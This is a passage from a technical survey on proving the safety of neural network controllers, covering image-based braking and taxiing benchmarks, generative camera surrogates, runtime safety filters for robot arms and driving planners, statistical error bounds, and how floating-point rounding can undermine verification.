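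An envelope for the braking car could permit any command that still leaves enough room to stop with full braking after the next 0.05 s. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25.2 m to stop under full braking. The envelope would allow a command of zero for one more step if the car were at least 25.9 m away, and would require some braking if it were closer. The proof covers the motion within each step as well as the moments when the controller updates.

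This envelope is more permissive than the barrier rule with α = 1, which already requires a command of 0.65 at 30 m. An envelope only has to exclude unsafe commands, so a network that brakes late and uncomfortably may still pass. On the other hand, an existing network is more likely to pass if the envelope is permissive.

Because the proofs are separate, developers who retrain the network have to repeat only the network check. The proof about the plant and the envelope remains valid as long as the car does not change. But someone must first find the envelope and its invariant region, which usually takes expert work.

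Checking the network can also be difficult because envelopes often contain products and squares, such as v² in the stopping distance, while many network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed the Mosaic algorithm, which splits a nonlinear question into approximate linear ones and uses exact calculation to tell real counterexamples from those created by the approximation. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, Mosaic is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the computers that run controllers round their numbers.

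The researchers applied VerSAILLE to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved that the networks were safe for an unlimited time in two scenarios. In other scenarios the networks were unsafe, and Mosaic identified all the regions of states where their advice violated the envelope.

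## What can be proved when the controller sees images?

Engineers can prove that an image-based controller keeps a machine safe, provided they first replace the camera with a mathematical model. In 2026 researchers settled every case in a braking benchmark this way, though with images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Such a proof covers the images that the model can produce, and nobody has yet proved that these include every image a real camera could take.

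Most closed-loop proofs so far concern controllers that receive the state directly. To bound the commands of an image-based controller over a range of states, a verifier also needs the set of images the camera could take in those states, and no known equation describes that set. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image that contains a car 5 m ahead. Such images vary with the light, the weather, the car's appearance and whatever else is in view.

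### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a network that generates images, now called a perception surrogate. The surrogate g takes the state x and a few numbers z, called latents, that represent everything else that can change the image. Feeding its output to the controller π gives an ordinary network, π(g(x, z)), that turns a few numbers into a command. A verifier can bound this network's output over a box of states and a box of latents, then apply forward or backward reachability as if the controller observed the state.

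Their test case was a light aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from 8-by-16-pixel grayscale images, and a simple formula converted these estimates into a steering angle. To build the surrogate, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 simulated images. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from the originals, which pushes the first to make them more realistic. Two latents covered variation such as whether a dash of the centreline was in view.

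Most verifiers of the time could not handle the GAN's architecture, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network to imitate it. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells is then invariant, so the proof holds for all later times.

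To check how well the surrogate covered the original images, Katz and colleagues also used a verifier to find the closest image it could generate to each training image. This confirmed a fault in an alternative surrogate, which seemed to generate only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that surrogate would have left out much of what the camera sees. The surrogate they used sometimes produced distorted images near the edges of the latent range, so they cut the range of each latent from ±1 to ±0.8. The training images came from a single 200 m stretch of one runway.

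### Why a grid can make a stopped car crash

Cai and colleagues extended the approach to the braking car, dividing the starting region into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Because of the grid, their one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even those almost 60 m from the obstacle at nearly zero speed. A car in the slowest row of cells is moving at 0.3 m/s or less and will stop within a few centimetres. But under gentle braking it loses less than 0.3 m/s in one step, so it may still be in the slowest row afterwards and may have rolled a centimetre into the next cell. The analysis then assumes that the car could be anywhere in that cell, again at up to 0.3 m/s. When this step is repeated, the calculated positions extend all the way to the obstacle, even though a real car would have stopped.

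The researchers unrolled two or three steps at a time, with the surrogate included, before returning to the grid. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more than three steps took too long to be practical. On the taxiing problem, the final set of reachable cells shrank from 661 with the earlier method to 240 with two unrolled steps.

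The braking controller was easier to verify when it updated less often. When it updated 10 times per second instead of 20, only 7.4% of the cells remained undecided, and at five updates per second only 3.5% did. The car moves further between updates, so rounding its state up to whole cells matters less. The number of cells with collisions rose by 1.7% and 4.4%, respectively, so an engineer might have to accept slightly less safety to get a more complete proof.

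### One image for each state

Latents make verification harder because the verifier must account for every combination of their values. A GAN's latents also have no clear physical meaning, so it is hard to know what range would match real conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latents by using a deterministic world model as the surrogate, a network that generates exactly one image for each state.

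They trained the surrogate to be most accurate where accuracy affects the controller. A program covers one patch of an image at a time, measures how much the controller's command changes, and gives more weight to the pixels that affect it most. A second part of the training objective penalises the surrogate if the controller reacts differently to a generated image and the original. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, this second part cut the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018, even though the images became slightly less accurate. Pixel accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a surrogate reproduces the closed loop.

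These controllers are strictly end to end, because one network maps a 96-by-96 image directly to a command. On four simulated tasks lasting 20 steps, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. When four quantities could vary, the method settled about 92% of the starting states for a pole balanced on a cart within 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. In the same time, it settled only 44% for a braking car that started just 6 to 8 m from the obstacle. In tests that separated the sources of error, the surrogate and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds on average, and the plant caused the rest.

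The narrower bounds come partly from leaving out real variation. A surrogate with one image per state cannot represent both noon and dusk, so a proof based on it does not cover changes in lighting. Training the surrogate against a particular controller also makes it specific to that controller. Geng and colleagues found that giving this part of the objective too much weight made the surrogate fit the controller but left it less accurate at matching the camera's images.

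### The braking benchmark in 2026

Akinwande and colleagues brought the variation back but gave it a physical meaning. In their stochastic world model, the state determines the layout of the scene, and the latents change its appearance by rescaling and shifting the image and the last layer of features before it. The colour version has a single latent, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof covers any change in the sun's height between steps, which is more than real conditions require. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, and trains in about half a minute.

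The analysis used the same 10,000 cells of distance and speed, with 20 updates per second. For each cell, a program first simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. If it confirms even one collision, it marks the whole cell as falsified, even if most of the cell's states are safe. For the remaining cells, the program computes bounds forward in time, splits cells where the bounds are too loose, and finally works backwards from a collision.

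| Surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method settled every cell of the grayscale benchmark in 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one graphics processor. Nearly all of that time went on cells that the earlier method had left open, while the 2,669 it had already proved took less than 10 hours. The earlier method's 374 hours are only roughly comparable, because they come from a mix of machines and its developers link the figure to the version with 10 updates per second. Working backwards made the biggest difference, settling 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. Unrolling, which the earlier method relied on, settled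 only three, and the researchers don't yet know why.

Most of the 3,464 falsified cells would be falsified under any controller. By the stopping-distance formula, about 3,300 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking comes too late, so only about 150 of the falsified cells reflect a fault in perception or control. When the GAN stands in for the camera, the car is safe almost everywhere that any controller could make it safe.

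However, the grayscale proof covers very little visual variation, close to one image for each distance. According to Cai and colleagues, the GAN draws each of its four latents from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A single draw falls in that range less than 1% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion.

The colour result is more informative because it covers every height of the sun. It settles about 82% of the cells, and 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved ones have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They could not verify the earlier colour GAN because the problem did not fit in the processor's memory. They do not claim that their bounds account for every arithmetic rounding error.

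Both versions are end to end only in the looser sense, because they join a perception network to a separate control network. The control network also receives the car's true speed, so the proof assumes a perfect speedometer, and the controller does not have to estimate speed from a sequence of images.

### What attention costs

The colour result also depends on replacing the benchmark's original perception network, which is hard to bound tightly because it uses attention. Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They then compared three perception networks, giving each about 10 GPU-hours and the same starting block of 100 cells.

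| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The first two networks are similar in size and accuracy, so the comparison suggests that attention roughly doubles verification time here. The largest network takes about an hour per cell but is more than twice as accurate. An engineer might have to choose between the network that works better and the one that is easier to verify. The block covers distances of about 11 to 17 m, so the ratios could differ at other distances.

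An older comparison shows a bigger gap. Cai and colleagues needed 3,609 hours for a version with attention and 374 for a convolutional one. But the version with attention also used colour images and had 22 convolutional layers instead of 8, so attention is only part of the explanation.

### Calculating the image from geometry

If the scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate how it will look instead of training a network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides an image into separate objects and works out how each one moves with the state. In a robot with two linked arms, for example, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. If the first arm's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, a program can compute upper and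 lower limits on the brightness of every pixel that the arm might cover. It then overlays the objects to get limits for the whole image and propagates these limits through the controller and the plant.

The method produced useful bounds several steps ahead for three simulated machines, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the images at that size took 4 to 26 seconds per step. The bounds grew looser with each step and tended to be looser for larger images. Each image size had its own controller, which may explain part of the difference between sizes.

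The limits are certain to contain every image that the geometric model can produce, whereas a learned generator may miss some of the images it is meant to cover, as Estornell and colleagues point out. But their method requires a scene that divides neatly into objects with known movements, which a drawn pendulum does and a street rarely does.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies a similar idea to more realistic scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are large collections of soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions. It bounds every image a camera could capture as it moves through a continuous range of positions. This could prove, for example, that no object comes into view while the camera turns through a given angle. Nearer blobs hide those behind them, so the image depends on the order of the blobs. When the camera's position is uncertain, so is that order, and allowing for every possible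 order makes the bounds looser. The proof applies only to the scene as it was reconstructed, so it would not cover a van that parked there later.

### Leaving the image out

Another approach replaces the image with an error in the estimated state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller receives x + e, where x is the true state and e can be any error within fixed limits. For each starting state, a program computes the smallest safety margin that any allowed sequence of errors could produce. The starting state is safe if that margin is positive. The program works backwards in time over a grid of states, using the Hamilton–Jacobi equation from control theory.

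For the taxiing aircraft, the researchers set the error limits using tests on simulated runway images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from its usual starting state if the errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of those observed. With limits covering 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller, but other settings of the controller's steering formula remained safe. Each calculation covered 20 seconds of motion and took at most two seconds. Engineers can use a result like this to determine how accurate the perception network has to be.

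The method can also handle neural controllers that take an estimated state as input. For a simulated lunar rover, bounding the network's commands with α,β-CROWN took about half an hour, and the rest of the analysis took about 20 seconds. The rover's position error grows while it drives in the dark, and the analysis showed how long it could safely wait before switching on its headlights. In a simpler rover test, the region that the verification tool NNV marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times larger than the method's. For a conventional controller, random simulation missed many unsafe states that the method found, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

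This approach needs no surrogate, and engineers could measure the error limits with a real camera. But it doesn't apply to a network that maps images straight to commands, because such a network never outputs an estimated state. The proof also assumes that errors stay within the limits, so it doesn't cover the roughly one in 310 observed errors that fall outside the 99.68% limits.

### Does a proof about the surrogate apply to the camera?

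Akinwande et al. state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and Cai et al. and Geng et al. say the same of their own results. In the braking benchmark, a driving simulator takes the place of the camera, so a proof about the surrogate would have to carry over first to the simulator and then to the road.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which a proof about the surrogate would also hold for the real camera. Suppose every image the camera could take in a state lies within a distance ε of some image the surrogate can generate for that state. If the verifier allows for an extra change of ε in every generated image, its bounds also cover the real images. The real system's next state is then inside the calculated set, and the same argument applies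 at each later step. The condition is an assumption. Ma, Wu and colleagues suggest that enough training data and a rich enough surrogate will satisfy it in practice, but they report no value for ε.

Their guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it treats the two sources of uncertainty differently. It covers the worst case over the surrogate's latents but only a random sample of starting states. If a verifier proves a fraction p of N sampled states safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

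p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The sample contained 2,000 states. At 95% confidence, the square-root term in the formula is about 0.03, so the guarantee is only 97% even if the verifier proves every sampled state safe. In that case, the 3/n formula used earlier for road miles gives 99.85%. Both figures apply only for a fixed number of steps and only if the assumption about ε holds.

Ma and colleagues also trained their controllers to be easier to verify. These controllers achieved higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods in a flight simulator, in a driving simulator and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. For the car, they took the driving simulator's surrogate and trained it further on 400 hand-labelled real photographs. The resulting surrogate is closer to a real camera than the others here, but the images were still only 8 by 16 pixels.

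Measurements suggest that ε would have to be large. On simulated frames held out from training, the colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues had a typical error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 grey levels per value. Over a whole 32-by-32 colour image, that is a Euclidean distance of about 6.5. To keep the resulting change in estimated distance below 10 m, the perception network's estimate could change by at most about 1.5 m per unit of change in the image. This limit accounts only for a typical error, but ε has to cover the worst one. The grayscale GAN behind the complete result is less accurate, with a typical error of 0.186 and a structural similarity of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for the colour model.

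Pixel errors may exaggerate the problem, because many of them don't affect the controller. In three of the four tasks that Geng and colleagues tested, the path of the car, cart or pendulum with the surrogate differed from its path with the original images by less than 1% of the range of possible states. In their braking task, the difference was 4.45%, only slightly better than the GAN's 5.26%. An engineer could measure how much the perception network's estimate changes when the original image replaces the generated one, add a margin for that change and repeat the proof. That margin would be much smaller than one based on every pixel.

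The margin would still come from a sample. The colour world model's test set contains 50 separate drives. If the change stayed within the margin on all 50, up to about 6% of similar drives could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one drive in 1,000 would take about 3,000 drives, all within the margin. Those drives would also have to resemble the ones the car will make. The existing 50 all took place in one simulated town, and the controller used the true distance instead of its camera.

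Failures found with a surrogate are easier to check than proofs. If the analysis finds a collision, an engineer can recreate the situation with the original camera or simulator and see whether the car crashes. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. An engineer can't check a cell that the analysis marks as safe in the same way, because that would mean trying every image the camera could take.

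## What guarantees can large driving and robot models have?

Large driving and robot models can have guarantees on the commands that reach the machine, but these guarantees come from separate software that checks or corrects the network's output. They hold only if that software has accurate information about the surroundings and a correct model of the machine. The networks are far too large for today's closed-loop proof methods.

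### Why developers guard the output

OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's in-car driving model has about 2 billion. The in-car model is about 20,000 times larger than the perception network in the colour braking benchmark, and 550 GPU-hours of analysis left part of that benchmark unresolved. Verifiers have handled networks larger than this perception network, but only for small changes to single photographs.

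Many robot models are hard to verify not only because of their size but also because they start with random numbers and refine them into a series of movements over several passes through the network. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested models that needed 10 to 100 passes. A proof would have to cover all the passes in sequence, for every possible random start. Guan and colleagues note that the public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results.

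A guard avoids these difficulties by treating the network as an unknown source of commands. The proof concerns the machine, the obstacles and the final command, so it still applies after developers retrain the network or replace it with a larger one.

### A trusted controller in reserve

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that engineers do not trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally developed the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines.

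For the braking car, the safe controller could be full braking. Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates where the car would be one step later. If full braking from there would still stop the car in time, the network keeps control. Otherwise the monitor brakes fully at once, which works because the previous check confirmed it would.

The switching rule therefore depends on knowing which states the safe controller can recover from, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains. Assuming too much grip can cause a collision, as in the earlier wet-road example, while assuming too little makes the monitor take over sooner than necessary.

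The fallback also has to suit the situation. Full braking may be dangerous with a lorry close behind, and a drone cannot stop its motors in flight. Some designs therefore have several fallbacks. A second copy of the same network would be a poor fallback because it would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes combining different algorithms or sensors instead, and extends the design from control to perception.

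### Correcting each command

A safety filter usually intervenes more gently than a Simplex monitor. Instead of handing control to another controller, it looks for the permitted command closest to the one the network chose. With a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For many machines, dh/dt is a linear function of the command u plus a constant. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds even with hundreds of constraints. The braking car has only one command, so whenever that command is below the barrier rule's minimum, the filter raises it to the minimum.

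The filter makes the same kind of correction as a constraint layer, but developers can add it to a finished network. If the machine starts in a safe state, it stays in one whatever the network outputs. This guarantee requires a correct state estimate, a correct model of the plant, a machine that follows the filtered command, and at least one permitted command at every step. It covers only the hazard that h describes and does not ensure the machine completes its task. Like a constraint layer, the filter will allow too little braking if the perception network overestimates the distance.

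### Filters on robot arms

Three recent projects added barrier filters to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. All three used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. None retrained the model to work with the filter.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and the first of these filters. A separate vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle from the instruction and an image of the scene. Depth cameras locate the obstacle, and a program encloses it and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids. The filter then keeps the ellipsoids apart with α = 10, so the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the obstacle, but only 0.1 m/s at 1 cm.

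This vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, used a signal inside π0.5 instead. They found that one of its attention heads, a component that weighs different parts of the image, reliably points to the object the robot is about to handle. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at every step.

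Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protected the whole arm and any object it holds. Their program builds a map of occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as its barrier and checks it at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

| What the filter protects | Runs without a collision, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Added time per step |
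|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, from one fixed obstacle | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% | 0.36 ms |
| Hand, from moving obstacles | 23.8%, 73.1% | 69.4%, 69.1% | 49 ms |
| Whole arm and held object | 23.1%, 91.2% | 49.1%, 55.5% | 8.5 ms |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the projects counted collisions differently and their times cover different work. The 0.36 ms excludes perception, while the 49 ms includes tracking the objects and barely fits within the 50 ms between commands.

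Wilkinson and colleagues reran the earlier filter under their own rules, and 73.0% of its runs were free of collisions. Their whole-arm filter therefore collided in about a third as many runs, but it completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for the earlier filter. The two filters finished tasks without any collision at similar rates, 52.1% and 54.4%.

When obstacles moved, a filter that located the obstacle only at the start had collisions in 71% of runs, compared with 76% with no filter. Park and colleagues' filter, which keeps updating the obstacle's position, had collisions in 27%. However, it relaxes the separation test, and they describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

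The theorem of Hu and colleagues assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand, so the remaining collisions don't contradict it. Their vision system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle or underestimated an obstacle's size, and parts of the arm that the filter ignored sometimes hit things. The whole-arm filter failed when the cameras never saw an obstacle or when a held object slipped. Wilkinson and colleagues also attribute some collisions to how the simulator handles contact. Both teams showed their filters working on real arms but gave no success rates for those tests.

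### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues took an approach closer to Simplex. Their filter, PACS, turns the model's next few movements into a path and slows or stops the robot along that path when necessary. At each check, PACS calculates everywhere the robot and nearby people could be, given limits on how fast people move. It lets the robot continue only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Each check takes 0.20 ms.

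PACS was tested on real robots in three tasks, which were sorting blocks beside a person, taking a block from a person's hand, and feeding with a fork. The feeding trials used a printed face, except for a demonstration with a real person. Some tasks allow light contact, so the safety rule limits the energy of an impact. Without the filter, the robots completed 79% of runs but broke a safety rule in every run, and they were in an unsafe state 56% of the time. With the filter, they completed 80% and broke no rule in 120 runs. By the 3/n formula, those runs alone are consistent with violations in up to 2.5% of similar runs. The formal guarantee is stronger, but it holds only if sensor error and human movement stay within the assumed limits.

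### Filters in driving planners

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) puts a barrier filter inside a planner that refines a random path into a driving plan. The filter changes the car's speed but keeps its planned steering. It corrects the plan after every refinement, so the network can adapt the rest of the plan to the correction.

In 68 simulated scenarios where the original planner always crashed, the method reduced the collision rate to 10.3%, compared with 74% to 89% for other safety methods. On a broader set of scenarios, the overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. However, planning took five times as long as with the original planner. At two plans per second, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m between plans. Correcting only the finished plan took 1.5 times as long as the original planner and left a collision rate of 16.9%.

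Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes converge on the vehicle from all sides. Their proof also has weaknesses that matter on a road. It assumes the car can stop instantly, and it counts only the car's own movement when calculating how fast the gap closes, so an oncoming car could still hit it. The planner receives the positions of tracked vehicles instead of camera images, so it is only loosely end to end.

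*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) trained an end-to-end planner with safety constraints and used guidance while driving, which reduced catastrophic failures on a standard benchmark by 48%. Guidance makes safe plans more likely but does not rule out unsafe ones. *JPPD* (2026), which describes another guided planner, states that a hard guarantee would still require a certified controller or a barrier filter.

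### Safety through training

Training can teach a model to avoid hazards that are hard to describe as distances. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a household robot model in simulated homes, penalizing it for actions such as colliding with furniture or disturbing fragile objects. The total penalty for violations fell by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and the success rate rose by 3.85%. For extreme failures, the project page reports a penalty of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the earlier method.

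The reason this gives no hard guarantee is in the training objective. Zhang and colleagues maximise the expected reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ b,

where c_t is the safety cost at step t, γ discounts later costs and b is the budget. The limit applies to the average over many runs. With a budget of 1, a policy could have 99 runs with no cost and one disastrous run with a cost of 100. Training may also fail to meet the budget, and a robot in a real home may meet situations that the simulator never produced.

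In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tried to reduce such failures by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training focuses on task performance while the critic rates the situation as safe, and on recovery otherwise. The critic learns from a vision-language model's safety ratings. On average over five test environments, safety costs were 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 0.13 higher. The critic can be wrong, though, and the finished robot has no filter to catch its mistakes.

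Another option is to train the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that take safety rules in ordinary language, including rules about the order of actions. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters worked from images. A learned filter also needs its own proof before it can provide a hard guarantee.

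### Bounds from past errors

A barrier filter needs a limit on the perception error, and nobody can yet prove one for a real camera. Conformal prediction provides a statistical limit. Suppose an engineer records the network's largest overestimate of the distance on each of 999 drives in the braking car. The engineer takes the 990th smallest of these calibration scores, say 4 m. On one new drive like the old ones, the largest overestimate is at most 4 m with probability at least 99%.

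This follows from counting. If the new drive comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the first 990 places, and so falls within the bound, is 990/1,000. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, for n scores and an allowed failure probability ε, the engineer uses the score in place (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the bound. The guarantee holds for networks of any size and errors with any distribution.

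The filter can now subtract 4 m from every distance estimate. If the model of the brakes is right and the car starts far enough away, the filter keeps the car safe throughout a new drive with probability at least 99%.

That probability is an average over all the sets of 999 drives the engineer might have recorded. But for about one set in 20, more than about 1.6% of later drives will exceed the bound.

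### When new cases differ from old ones

The counting argument fails if conditions change. A bound calculated from summer drives may be far too low in fog, and you can't tell this from the calculation.

It also fails if the scores do not come from separate cases. At 20 frames per second, 999 consecutive frames cover only about 50 seconds of one drive. Even a valid bound for each frame would not cover a whole 238-step run, because the risks at each step can add up. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) avoids both problems by scoring whole runs from independently chosen starting states. Each run's score is its smallest safety margin with the filter on. If all 999 runs were safe, the method would give a safety probability of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, the same as the 3/n formula.

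Calibration is harder when a controller's actions change the data it collects. Suppose the engineer recorded the 999 drives before adding the 4 m margin. With the margin, the car brakes earlier and photographs the obstacle from different distances, so the old scores no longer apply to the new drives. Recalibrating gives a different margin, which changes the driving again.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) tries to fix this for controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions. The method bounds how much a policy update could change the data and allows for that change in advance. As a simple example, suppose an engineer can prove that an update raises the largest overestimate on any drive by at most 0.5 m. A bound of 4.5 m then holds for the updated controller with the same 99% probability, and drives with that controller can supply the next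 calibration set. Adaptive methods, which adjust the bound as errors appear, generally give no such guarantee for control. But for a controller that works from images, proving the 0.5 m limit would again require a model of the camera.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with a policy that developers know is safe and caps how much more likely a new policy can make any behaviour. With a cap of 2, a 1% chance of failure can rise to at most 2%. The cap has to apply to the whole run, because if each action could become 1% more likely, a run of 238 steps could become about 11 times as likely.

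### Does the guarantee belong to the network?

One view of filtered systems is that the guarantee belongs to the filter. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), run-time protection is meant to limit what the learned controller may do, not to make that controller verifiable. The equipment that filters need supports this view. On the real robot, Wilkinson and colleagues mapped obstacles with two laser scanners, two stereo cameras and an object detector. Their guarantee depends on these separately engineered parts, which end-to-end learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

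Guan and colleagues argue that developers can add run-time checks and keep end-to-end learning, because the network still proposes the plan. A person standing beside the robot cares whether the arm hits them, and a filter can prevent a collision without making the network easier to understand.

Engineers can reasonably call the combined system an end-to-end controller with a guarantee on its final commands, as long as they also state the conditions. The network alone has no such guarantee. For example, if the conditions fail because the detector misses a glass on the table, the filter permits any movement towards it, and only the network's training can prevent a collision.

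### What filtering costs in performance

Hu and colleagues found that their filter raised the average success rate, partly because a robot that knocks over an obstacle may then be unable to reach its target. But on the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% when the filter could also change the hand's rotation.

Römer and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion in simulation, where a ball moved around the table. The model completed 70% of tasks with safety checks switched off, 69% to 72% with braking along the planned path, and only 4% with a barrier filter. The barrier filter pushed the arm into positions absent from the training data, and the model often failed to recover. An unfiltered controller that moved the hand directly completed 91%, so translating the model's output into joint movements also reduced task completion.

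Braking along the path keeps the robot in familiar positions and works well if the obstacle is a hand that soon moves away. It is less useful for a box that stays there, because the robot may wait forever. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. A barrier filter can steer the robot around the box, but the model's actions may conflict with the filter's corrections. In one group of tasks, the whole-arm filter reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these failures happened because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

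Training the model with the filter in place might reduce this drawback, as it did for the simulated drone with a learned backup policy. A filter could also use a smaller safety margin when the network is likely to be right. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) reports early tests of such a filter on a small racing car. In the conditions it was designed for, the car matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter, and outside them it was as safe as with the most cautious one. The method sets the margin from a confidence score, so a wrong output with a high score would still get the smaller margin.

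## Why can a controller with a proof still fail in the world?

A controller with a correct proof can still fail because the proof describes a mathematical model, and the real machine may differ from it. Chips round numbers, brakes wear, and a camera may produce images that the image generator used to model it never would. The specification can also be wrong, so a machine may meet it exactly and still hurt someone. These errors differ greatly in size and in how easily engineers can allow for them.

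### Rounding

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so a result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

Rounding can break properties that look obvious. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never falls as x rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. The paper also notes that number-conversion errors in conventional software have destroyed a $370 million rocket and caused an air-defence missile to fail, which led to deaths.

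*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in verified networks. Jia and Rinard darkened a photograph until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then made tiny random changes within the proved range until the software running the network gave a different answer. This worked in 82 of 320 cases across two sets of images and five ways of computing the network's convolutions. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

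Those photographs were at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so we can infer little about ordinary inputs from the success rate. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three normally trained classifiers at the usual disturbance sizes and found no counterexample for any certified test image. The rounding errors were much smaller than the margins.

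Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a chip it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had counterexamples. On small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false. To fix this, Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the network's margin to cover that as well. The check still takes only milliseconds per image.

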